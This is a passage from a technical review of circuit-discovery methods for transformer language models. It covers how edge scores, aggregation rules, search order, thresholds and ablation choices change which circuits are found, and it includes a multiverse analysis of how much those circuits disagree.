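Wu and colleagues suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This makes "one circuit per task" true by definition, so it is no longer a finding about the model. The definition would still help predict where an intervention will work, if someone can decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Different edges may also carry out the same computation, in which case the definition would split one procedure into several tasks.

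### Sparse training as a remedy

If models use redundant circuits for different templates, training might force them to merge those circuits. Gao and colleagues showed in 2025 that transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero have smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether such merging explains the smaller circuits. They used two Python tasks: closing a string with the matching quotation mark, and distinguishing "else", which is followed by a colon and a new line, from "elif", which is followed by a condition.

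The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits found with different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
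| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights have more overlap between their circuits for different templates. But the sparse model closest to the dense one in test loss, which has 3.7 million nonzero weights, shows no more overlap than the dense model, and shows less on quotation marks. Models that also had sparse activations mostly showed even less overlap, although CEAP may miss some of their edges' effects.

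Overlap between the two tasks also rose with sparsity, by about as much as overlap between the quotation-mark templates. A model with fewer weights may have to reuse the same components for everything, including separate procedures for separate templates. Wu and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from this reuse and how much from a shared procedure. The dense model's overlaps of 0.37 and 0.39 are also well above the near-zero overlap in the agreement task. Two equal-sized circuits with an index of 0.37 share about 54% of their edges, so the template changed the circuits less in these Python tasks, even in the dense model.

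## Edge scores, averaging and search order

When the model, prompts, metric and ablation rule are fixed, a search still needs a formula for scoring edges, a way to combine scores from different prompts and an order in which to consider the edges. Users often leave these settings at the software's defaults, but each can change the circuit.

### Where to take the slope

Most searches estimate edge scores from gradients. Suppose the input moves in $K$ equal steps along a straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings ($k = 0$) to the clean prompt's ($k = K$). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, let $a_k$ be the output of $u$ at point $k$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. The three main scores are then

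$$\text{EAP} = (a_K - a_0) \cdot g_K,$$

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k,$$

$$\text{Conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a_{k+1} - a_k) \cdot g_k .$$

The first formula is the EAP formula from earlier, with the metric instead of the loss. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average slope. Conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation over that step.

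An edge whose effect saturates shows why the rankings differ. Suppose the metric is the sum of separate contributions from edges A, B and C, and the input moves in three steps. A's activation rises by 1, 1 and 4, but its contribution stops growing once the activation reaches 2, so its slopes are 1, 1 and 0. B's activation rises by 1 on each step and C's by 1/3, and both have a slope of 1 throughout. The table also includes a shortcut that averages only the slopes at the two ends, which Méloux and colleagues call "clean-corrupted".

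| Score | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, A, C |
| EAP | 0 | 3 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Clean-corrupted | 3 | 3 | 1 | A and B tie, then C |
| EAP-IG | 4 | 3 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Conductance | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, A, C |

EAP misses A because the slope at the clean end is 0. EAP-IG overrates A because it multiplies the whole rise of 6 by the average slope of 2/3, even though the last 4 units of that rise have no effect. Conductance avoids this error by multiplying those 4 units by 0. EAP-IG would keep the wrong edge if the circuit were limited to one edge, and EAP would include a wrong edge if the limit were two.

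In EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues take the gradient at points 1 to $K$, which includes the clean end instead of the corrupted one. With KL divergence as the metric, the gradient at the clean end is 0, so one of their five points contributes nothing. Another version of EAP-IG interpolates between the clean and corrupted outputs of each node instead of between the input embeddings. Hanna and colleagues report that it performs about as well but is slower, because the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model.

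### What conductance guarantees

Wu and colleagues built CEAP (conductance-based EAP) on the third formula. They prove that conductance satisfies additive order preservation. This means that when a function is a sum of separate branches, as in the three-edge example, one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. Conductance satisfies this because the slope multiplied by each small change, added up along the path, equals the branch's total effect. EAP-IG doesn't satisfy it, and their counterexample works much like edge A because the activation moves fastest where the output is flat.

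The theorem doesn't cover branches that interact, and attention heads make branches interact by multiplying attention weights by the values they copy. Suppose the metric is $pq + 0.7r$, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ all go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. Setting $p$ back to 0 lowers the metric by 1, while setting $r$ back to 0 lowers it by 0.7. Conductance and EAP-IG both split the credit for the product, giving $p$ and $q$ 0.5 each, so they rank $r$ first with 0.7. Plain EAP gives $p$ a score of 1 and correctly ranks it above $r$.

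Wu and colleagues argue that sums of branches are still informative, because the residual stream is a sum and a first-order approximation to any other way of mixing branches is also a sum. But a first-order approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a name in the prompt may not be one.

### Does CEAP give more stable circuits?

To test CEAP's stability, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000. They ran the search on each sample and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits, at a range of circuit sizes. They repeated this for each template of subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

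CEAP's overlap was "higher than, or at least on par with" that of EAP-IG. The paper shows the gain as curves and gives no overall figure. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so its stability didn't come from returning the same irrelevant edges every time.

Wu and colleagues describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP. Its error is fixed for any one prompt but can differ between prompts. If edge A's last rise were 2 instead of 4 on another prompt, its true effect would still be 2, but its EAP-IG score would fall from 4 to about 2.7, below B's score of 3. Conductance would give A a score of 2 on both prompts. EAP-IG's average scores would therefore depend more on which prompts the sample included.

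More accurate scores did not consistently produce more faithful circuits. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges along a path where every activation moves from corrupted to clean. When a circuit is tested, most edges stay at their corrupted values, so the remaining activations follow a different path.

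CEAP's advantage may also depend on the number of steps. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues used five. The formulas for EAP-IG and conductance are identical with a single step, so CEAP's advantage may be smaller with five steps than with 200.

### Mean or median

A search then has to combine each edge's scores from all the prompts. For example, one edge might score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 on five prompts, while another scores 1 on each.

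| Edge | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first edge ranks higher by mean, and the second ranks higher by median. Adding up the scores gives the same ranking as the mean, as long as every edge has a score on every prompt.

Which is better depends on where the 10 comes from. If it comes from a bad gradient estimate, the median is better because the 10 doesn't affect it. If the fifth prompt uses a different template, the edge may be essential for that template, and using the median would discard it. Any edge that does nothing on more than half of the prompts has a median score of 0, so a circuit for mixed templates could lose all the edges that matter only for the less common ones.

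The mean also fits the usual faithfulness test better, because an edge's mean score estimates its effect on the metric averaged over the dataset. The median has no such interpretation. When scores are normally distributed, the median also needs about 57% more prompts to match the mean's precision.

### Seven configurations of one search

Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They varied the score, how scores were combined and the ablation rule, then measured each circuit's Jaccard index with the "median circuit" of the seven. On each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven, so it is probably the one most similar to the others on average. Each cell gives a circuit's number of edges and its Jaccard index with the median circuit.

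| Score | Combined by | Ablation | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted value | 23; 0.417 | 3; 0.286 | 18; 0.536 |
| EAP-IG, node outputs | Sum | Corrupted value | 17; 0.098 | 12; 0.125 | 24; 0.531 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted value | 10; 0.086 | 6; 1.000 | 21; 0.840 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28; 1.000 | 7; 0.182 | 24; 0.960 |
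| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Position-wise mean | 33; 0.298 | 6; 1.000 | 22; 0.808 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted value | 16; 0.571 | 7; 0.182 | 25; 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Corrupted value | 16; 0.419 | 9; 0.071 | 16; 0.577 |

The lowest overlap on Greater-Than, 0.086, comes from a circuit that differs from the median circuit in both the ablation rule and how scores are combined. The effects of these two differences can be separated using the circuits' sizes and overlaps. An overlap of 0.571 between circuits of 16 and 28 edges means that they share 16 edges, so the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. Replacing the mean with corrupted values therefore removed edges without adding any.

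The circuit based on median scores shares only 3 edges with the same 28-edge circuit. It therefore shares at most 3 with the 16-edge circuit contained in those 28 edges, which gives the median and 16-edge circuits a Jaccard index of at most 3/23, or 0.13. Their configurations differ only in whether they use the median or the sum, so that choice must account for most of the disagreement. On subject-verb agreement, however, the same change removed only 4 of 25 edges.

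A similar calculation shows that the two versions of EAP-IG can select mostly different edges. On Greater-Than, interpolating node outputs instead of inputs gives a circuit that shares at most 4 edges with the 16-edge circuit, a Jaccard index of at most 0.14. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless found that the two versions perform about equally well.

The 0.071 on IOI is harder to interpret because it reflects more than a change of score and amounts to a single shared edge out of 14. Méloux and colleagues cite it as the overlap between EAP-IG and clean-corrupted, and conclude that variants of EAP isolate different artefacts. But the median circuit on IOI came from EAP-IG with either median scores or position-wise means, while the clean-corrupted circuit used summed scores and corrupted values.

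The circuits in this comparison have only 3 to 33 edges, and many don't reproduce the behaviour. Their predictions differ from the full model's on 69% to 82% of IOI prompts and 73% to 76% of subject-verb agreement prompts. All five IOI circuits that use corrupted values have an error of 0.69, whether they have 3 edges or 12, while the two that use means have errors of 0.72 and 0.82. The error seems to depend more on the ablation rule than on the edges, as expected if the circuits did very little. As with the same paper's bootstrap circuits, the disagreement is only weak evidence about mechanisms, but it shows that default settings change which edges score highest.

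### Why the order of visits matters

ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, doesn't need to combine separate edge scores, but each decision depends on which edges it has already deleted. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, and either is enough to produce the right answer. If ACDC visits A first, deleting it doesn't change the answer, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. If it visits B first, it keeps A instead. The two circuits have no edges in common, and neither is better than the other.

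The order in which ACDC visits edges can affect which ones it keeps, even when no single edge could produce the behaviour alone. When KL divergence is close to zero, it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the output. Suppose removing any one of three edges shifts the output by the same amount in the same direction, so that the divergence is 0.01 with one edge removed, 0.04 with two and 0.09 with all three. The first removal adds 0.01, the second 0.03 and the third 0.05. With a threshold of 0.04, ACDC deletes the first two edges it visits and keeps the third, although all three are equally important.

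Methods that score all edges at once avoid this problem. With exact patching, though, two interchangeable edges each score 0, so the circuit may lose both. EAP-IG can give each edge part of the credit and keep both. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each edge independently may be less accurate than a search like ACDC.

The rule for assembling a circuit from the scores also makes each edge's inclusion depend on other edges. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. They then remove any node or edge that is no longer connected to both the input and the output. If an edge into a head has a very high score but the head's only outgoing edge narrowly misses selection, the head and its incoming edge are both removed.

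### Reordering the heads in ACDC

ACDC works backwards from the output, which determines the order of the layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the order in which ACDC visits them is arbitrary. By default, it follows their index numbers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tested this choice on IOI in GPT-2 small by changing only the order of heads within each layer, with the threshold fixed at 0.00398.

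| Ablation rule | Average edges per run | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

Dividing the number of edges found in every run by the number found in at least one gives 0.29 for resampling and 0.04 for zero ablation. These ratios aren't comparable with the Jaccard index of two circuits, because each additional run can only lower them. Comparing the shared edges with the size of the average circuit is more informative. About half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run under resampling, but only 14% did under zero ablation. The 302 edges shared under zero ablation are still more than chance would produce, since two random circuits of 2,195 edges would share about 148, and more circuits would share fewer.

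*All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats these results as evidence that ACDC does not recover a uniquely determined circuit. That is a fair conclusion, especially as changing the order of heads did little harm to the circuits' quality, so there is no reason to treat any one run's circuit as the IOI circuit. But the resampling result also shows that a substantial core of edges doesn't depend on the order. The test doesn't show whether the remaining edges are interchangeable routes or small contributions that ACDC deletes until the next deletion would exceed the threshold. The order of heads is an arbitrary choice, like the random seed in methods that learn masks, so a researcher can vary it to find out which edges ACDC keeps regardless of order.

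The larger disagreement under zero ablation may be due to circuit size rather than greater sensitivity to search order. In Li and Janson's measurements, zeroing a component caused about twice the average KL divergence of using a matched corrupted prompt. The same threshold therefore allows fewer deletions under zero ablation, and here it left circuits about six times as large. Adjusting the threshold until both rules gave circuits of about 350 edges would separate the effect of the ablation rule from that of size.

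## Thresholds, edge budgets and sparsity weights

Every search needs a rule for how many edges to keep. ACDC uses a threshold, EAP uses a fixed number of edges (the edge budget), and methods that learn masks use a penalty per kept edge (the sparsity weight).

With an edge budget, the researcher sets the size of the circuit and then finds out how faithful it is. With a threshold or a sparsity weight, neither the size nor the faithfulness is known until the search ends. A researcher who wants a particular size can try several values. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, ran ACDC at various thresholds and picked a circuit similar in size to one from DiscoGP, their mask-learning method. A mask-learning method can also penalise the distance from a target density (the share of edges to keep), which makes it behave much as if it had an edge budget.

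### The units of a threshold

A threshold is in the units of the metric, so the same number can select different edges under different metrics. In the earlier three-token example, removing edge A changed the logit difference by 0 and removing edge B changed it by 1, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps only B. With KL divergence, the same threshold keeps only A (0.154 for A, 0.065 for B), and with probability difference it keeps both (0.154 for A, 0.284 for B). The base of the logarithm can also change which edges are kept, because KL divergence in bits is 1.44 times its value in natural units. B's effect is 0.065 in natural units and 0.094 in bits, so it passes a threshold of 0.08 only in bits.

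The ablation rule also affects which heads a threshold keeps. In the earlier two-head example, a threshold of 3 keeps only head A under zero ablation, only head B under resampling, and neither under mean ablation.

A threshold doesn't transfer between models either. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task and chose a threshold for each of five Pythia models. In the task, the model sees five words, a sixth, ten others and then the first five again, and must produce the sixth.

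| Model | Edges in the graph | Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 |

ACDC's threshold limits how much each edge deletion can increase the circuit's divergence from the full model, but it doesn't limit the total. At the same threshold, the Pythia-1B circuit diverges twice as much from its model as the Pythia-70M circuit does. In Pythia-410M, ACDC deleted about 77,000 edges, and the final divergence was over 1,000 times the threshold.

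To choose these values, Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001. They chose from those where no other threshold gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the model. Neighbouring thresholds differed by a factor of 2.5, and moving one step up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. If one circuit is 2.5 times the size of another, their Jaccard index can be at most 0.4. But a measure of how well circuits worked on prompts other than their own changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, so the edges added or removed may have mattered little to performance.

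Changing ACDC's threshold can also swap one edge for another. Suppose edges X and Y are near duplicates. Deleting X while Y is present changes the metric by 0.010, deleting Y while X is present changes it by 0.004, and deleting the remaining edge after the other is gone changes it by 1. If ACDC tests X first with a threshold of 0.02, it deletes X and keeps Y. With a threshold of 0.005, it keeps X and deletes Y. The two circuits are the same size but share no edges. This can't happen when a method takes the top edges from a fixed ranking, because a larger budget only adds edges.

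### Borderline edges

An edge whose score is close to the threshold can be in the circuit for one sample of prompts and out of it for the next. Take an edge with a true mean score of 0.012 and a threshold of 0.010. If its score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts, the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of $0.02/\sqrt{100} = 0.002$. The true mean is then one standard error above the threshold. If the errors are roughly normal, the search drops the edge with probability

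$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.010 - 0.012}{0.002}\right) = \Phi(-1) \approx 0.16 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent samples disagree about the edge when one keeps it and the other drops it, which happens about $2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 = 27\%$ of the time.

An edge with a true mean of 0.008 is below the threshold but still gets into the circuit in 16% of samples. A network probably has many more weak edges than strong ones, so the edges just below a threshold can outnumber those just above it. The table gives the expected numbers for a graph with 50 strong edges, 200 slightly above the threshold and 1,000 slightly below it.

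| True mean score | Edges | In one sample's circuit | In both of two circuits | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above 0.010 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.012 | 200 | 168 | 142 | 195 |
| 0.008 | 1,000 | 159 | 25 | 292 |
| Total | 1,250 | 377 | 217 | 537 |

The Jaccard index is 217/537, or 0.40, although all 50 strong edges are in every circuit. Using 400 prompts instead of 100 halves the standard error and raises the index to about 0.82. Raising the threshold to 0.016 with the original 100 prompts gives a similar index, 0.85, because few edges then score near the cut-off. However, the circuit loses nearly all of the 200 edges with a mean of 0.012, whose combined effect could be large. An edge budget has the same problem with edges near the bottom of the selected list.

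### Removing disconnected edges

The final circuit may have fewer edges than the researcher asked for. Hanna and colleagues build a circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they consider only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score. Every node then has a path to the output, but some may have no incoming edges, and a final step removes those nodes along with their outgoing edges.

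On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, this final step removed every edge from EAP's circuits at budgets of 100 and 200. At a budget of 1,000, it left 807 edges in EAP's circuit and 916 in EAP-IG's. EAP's large losses seem unusual, since Wu and colleagues used the same procedure with EAP-IG and CEAP and found that the final circuits were usually close to the requested size.

Removing disconnected edges can also magnify the effect of a borderline edge. If a head's only outgoing edge is the one with a true mean of 0.012, the circuit loses the head and all its incoming edges in 16% of samples, even if the incoming edges' scores are stable.

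*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes how Nikankin and colleagues replace the greedy search with integer linear programming. This technique makes all the yes-or-no choices together to get the best total under a set of constraints, whereas a greedy search never revises an earlier choice.

### How a sparsity weight treats redundant edges

When DiscoGP masks only edges, it minimises

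$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} p_e ,$$

where $p_e$ is the current probability that the mask keeps edge $e$, and $\lambda_s$ is the sparsity weight. The first term is large when the circuit fails to predict the full model's answers. The second is large when the edges outside the circuit can still do the task. Each kept edge costs $\lambda_s/|E|$, so the same weight would charge eight times as much per edge in Pythia-1B as in Pythia-410M, which has eight times as many edges.

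This approach has a limit when edges are redundant. Suppose either edge A or edge B is enough for the task, removing both adds a penalty of 1, and each edge kept adds 0.1.

| Edges kept | Loss on the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping A alone and keeping B alone tie for the lowest total. Any penalty per edge between 0 and 1 gives the same tie, so tuning the sparsity weight doesn't break it. The penalty forces a choice between the two edges, although nothing in the network favors either one.

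The starting values of the masks can decide the outcome. Suppose there are two masks, $a$ and $b$, and the total loss is $(1-a)(1-b) + 0.1(a+b)$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate of $0.9 - b$ and $b$ at a rate of $0.9 - a$, so any gap between them grows. If $a$ starts at 0.51 and $b$ at 0.50, both rise at first, but $a$ ends at 1 and $b$ at 0. Real searches also add random noise to the masks during training, so the random seed can decide the outcome too.

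The search can even settle on the worse edge. If each edge adds a penalty of 0.1, and A alone leaves a loss of 0.02 while B alone leaves none, the total is 0.12 with A and 0.10 with B. But once the search has settled on A, adding B raises the penalty by 0.1 and reduces the loss by only 0.02.

DiscoGP's completeness term could break the tie. If keeping only A leaves B able to do the task, and the term adds 0.15 for that, the total rises to 0.25, and keeping both edges gives the lowest total, 0.2. On IOI, the edges outside DiscoGP's edge-only circuit reached 57.5% accuracy, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But that test runs all the leftover edges together, so a smaller subset might still do the task.

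### Faithfulness and overlap at different sizes

The gap between two methods often depends on circuit size, so comparing them at a single size can be misleading. Hanna and colleagues tested budgets from 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if no circuit was faithful by 1,000. On the gender-bias task, circuits from exact patching beat those from EAP and EAP-IG only up to 500 edges. On the task of naming a capital city's country, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 above EAP's at every size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until the budget reached 1,000 edges.

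The overlap between circuits also changes with their size, and more overlap doesn't always mean greater faithfulness. EAP-IG's top edges matched those from exact patching better than EAP's did, but only for about the first 50 edges. On subject-verb agreement, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. This was probably because EAP's circuit lacked one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP block.

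Makou and colleagues compared same-size circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG on the copying task. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits reached 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's reached 2–15%. Makou and colleagues explain that methods like EAP-IG score each edge independently, so the top edges may not form a connected circuit. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison favoured ACDC because the circuit sizes came from a sweep of ACDC's thresholds. EAP-IG might have matched ACDC if its circuits had been somewhat larger.

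ACDC also did badly when Yu and colleagues compared circuits of similar sizes on IOI with zero ablation. ACDC's circuit, with 2.45% of the edges, had an accuracy of 51.6%, barely above guessing. DiscoGP's edge-only circuit, with 2.97% of the edges, had an accuracy of 100%, and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect down to about 1% of the edges. But the comparison was unfair despite the similar sizes, because DiscoGP had trained its masks under zero ablation, while ACDC had searched with patched activations.

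### Signed and absolute scores

Researchers who set an edge budget must also decide how to treat edges that work against the right answer. Suppose a model has four edges with scores of +5, −4, +3 and +1, whose effects add up to the model's total of 5. One rule ranks the edges by absolute score and another by signed score. Nikankin and colleagues mix the two, reserving a fixed share of the budget for the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute score. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuit each rule selects. For the mixed rule, the reserved share is three quarters of the budget, rounded to whole edges.

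| Edges kept | Absolute | Signed | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average faithfulness | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are simplified versions of CPR and CMD, the two scores from *MIB*. The signed rule does best on CPR, which measures performance, and the mixture does best on CMD, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model.

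*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because the metric can penalise a method for correctly finding negative edges. This happens to the absolute rule in the example, which adds the −4 edge second, as its strength warrants, and sees faithfulness fall to 0.2. But the resulting circuit does behave unlike the model, because it lacks the +3 edge that offsets much of the −4. A circuit can therefore fail to match the model's behaviour even when its edges are ranked correctly.

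The choice between signed and absolute scores seems to have a large effect. In the shared task's results for IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. The same circuits can't have produced both values, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. Most likely, the CMD circuits used absolute scores and the CPR circuits used signed ones.

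Nikankin and colleagues also drop edges whose scores change sign when they resample the prompts. This works like a threshold measured in standard errors, so it doesn't depend on the metric's units. Their full method, which includes the mixture and the integer programming, slightly improved CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, from EAP-IG's 0.03 to 0.02. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was much worse than EAP-IG's, at 0.45 against 0.14.

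### How *MIB* combines ten sizes

*MIB* tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It joins the ten faithfulness values with straight lines and computes CPR and CMD from the resulting areas. To compare different kinds of circuit, it counts a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole nodes use up the edge budget quickly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.38 when it selects nodes and 0.03 when it selects edges.

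The areas give half of their weight to circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only about 1% to circuits with less than 1% of the edges. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same score a method would get if its circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior even with half of the edges.

If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% onwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on IOI in GPT-2 small. A low CMD therefore doesn't show that a method works at 1–2% of the edges, the size that Hanna and colleagues aim for. A logarithmic size axis would give small circuits more weight, and publishing the whole faithfulness curve would let readers check the size they care about.

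## What happens when several settings vary at once

Most of the experiments so far changed one setting and left the others alone. A test like that measures the setting's effect only at the values the other settings happened to have. Suppose a search finds IOI circuits of these sizes:

| Ablation rule | Corrupted prompt with a third name | Corrupted prompt with the first two names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
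| Zero | 500 edges | 500 edges |
| Resample | 200 edges | 50 edges |

Zero ablation takes no values from the corrupted prompt, so changing the prompt has no effect in the first row. A researcher who starts from zero ablation with a third name and changes one setting at a time would conclude that the corrupted prompt doesn't matter and that switching to resampling removes 300 edges. They would then expect changing both to leave 200 edges, but it leaves 50. This is called an interaction, because the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reports a real interaction between batch size and learning rate, in research on why networks trained on large batches may generalise worse.

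Finding interactions between settings requires running them in combination. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices, or a sample of them, and reports the full spread of results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, gives an example with 36 analyses of the same data, from four decisions with three, two, three and two options. Seven settings with three options each need 15 runs when changed one at a time, and 2,187 for the full grid. Short and colleagues also warn that two individually defensible options may not be defensible together.

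### 15,840 specifications of one search

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, applies this method to IOI in GPT-2 small. The grid crosses seven settings, including the metric, the ablation rule, the source of the corrupted prompts and the random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation. Mahale registered the grid before running it, which makes it harder to select only the most striking results. The experiments used AutoCircuit, the software library released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

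Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The other 52.3% failed a selection rule that Mahale had also fixed in advance. About half of the circuits came from one metric, so the pooled results lean towards that metric. The mean Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. Mahale puts the overlap at about 45 times what would be expected by chance.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that describes how the system reaches its decisions. Mahale also asks whether two competent analysts, using the same tool with different defensible settings, would file the same description. A fixed rule, written as ordinary code with no language model involved, turns each circuit into a structured statement that includes the circuit's size class and the band of layers it falls in. Two circuits with no edges in common can therefore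 give the same statement, so this comparison is less strict than the Jaccard index.

The statements still differed in 73.2% of pairs. The two most common ones placed the behaviour in the early layers and in the late layers, so this was not a disagreement over details. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits give statement $c$, the share of pairs that differ is approximately

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{n_c}{N}\right)^2 .$$

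The most common statement in Mahale's grid came from 41.1% of the circuits, so the other 58.9% produced different statements. If four statements were equally common, that figure would be 75%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if its share is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of dissent. The most common statement here could be filed only if $\alpha$ were at least 0.589.

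$F$ also depends on how finely the rule divides circuits. If the rule allowed only two statements, $F$ could hardly exceed 50%, and with hundreds it could approach 100%. The 73.2% therefore reflects the choice of rule as much as it reflects circuit discovery.

### Standardising one setting

A regulator might try to solve the problem by prescribing one setting. Mahale measured how far $F$ falls when a single setting is fixed.

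| Setting held fixed | Fall in $F$ |
|---|---|
| Metric | 0.138 |
| Ablation rule | 0.030 |
| Random seed | 0.001 |

The metric matters most, but fixing it still leaves statements differing in 59.4% of pairs. Mahale concludes that no single setting is responsible.

A setting can affect the result even if its number in this table is small. Suppose one ablation rule gives an early-layer statement with the first corrupted prompt and a late-layer statement with the second, while another rule does the reverse. In a large grid with equal numbers of each combination, half of all pairs of circuits differ, and half still differ if we fix only the ablation rule or only the corrupted prompt. Fixing both removes all the disagreement.

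Circuit size seems to show a similar pattern. The interaction between the ablation rule and the source of the corrupted prompts explains 78.8% of the variance in size, even though standardising the ablation rule alone hardly changes how often the statements differ. This interaction is plausible because the corrupted prompt affects the replacement values under only some ablation rules.

The exact share is less reliable. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cautions that researchers often rank decisions by fitting a regression to the multiverse, and that this ranking can mislead if the regression misses the pattern in the results. The calculation is also harder here because more than half of the grid is missing. If some combinations of settings are missing more often than others, the effects of those settings overlap, and the variance can be divided between them in more than one way.

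### Circuit size as a confounder

The search determines a circuit's size, which is not one of the seven settings, and the surviving circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. Differences in size limit the overlap. For example, a 10-edge circuit and a 500-edge circuit can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.02. Based on the number of circuits at each size, the index cannot exceed 0.04 in about 47% of all pairs, whichever edges the circuits contain. Size differences alone therefore come close to forcing the median down to the observed 0.04.

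The statement also depends directly on circuit size. About a fifth of all pairs have the same number of edges. Of those pairs, 27.5% give different statements, while the figure for the rest works out at about 85%. Mahale acknowledges that fixing the size reduces $F$ more than standardising any of the seven settings does.

Mahale also applied the same rule to random circuits. When all sizes are pooled, the statements for discovered circuits differ more often than those for random circuits. When circuits are compared only with others of the same size, the statements differ for 27.5% of discovered pairs and 42.3% of random pairs.

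| Edges | Discovered circuits | $F$, discovered | $F$, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

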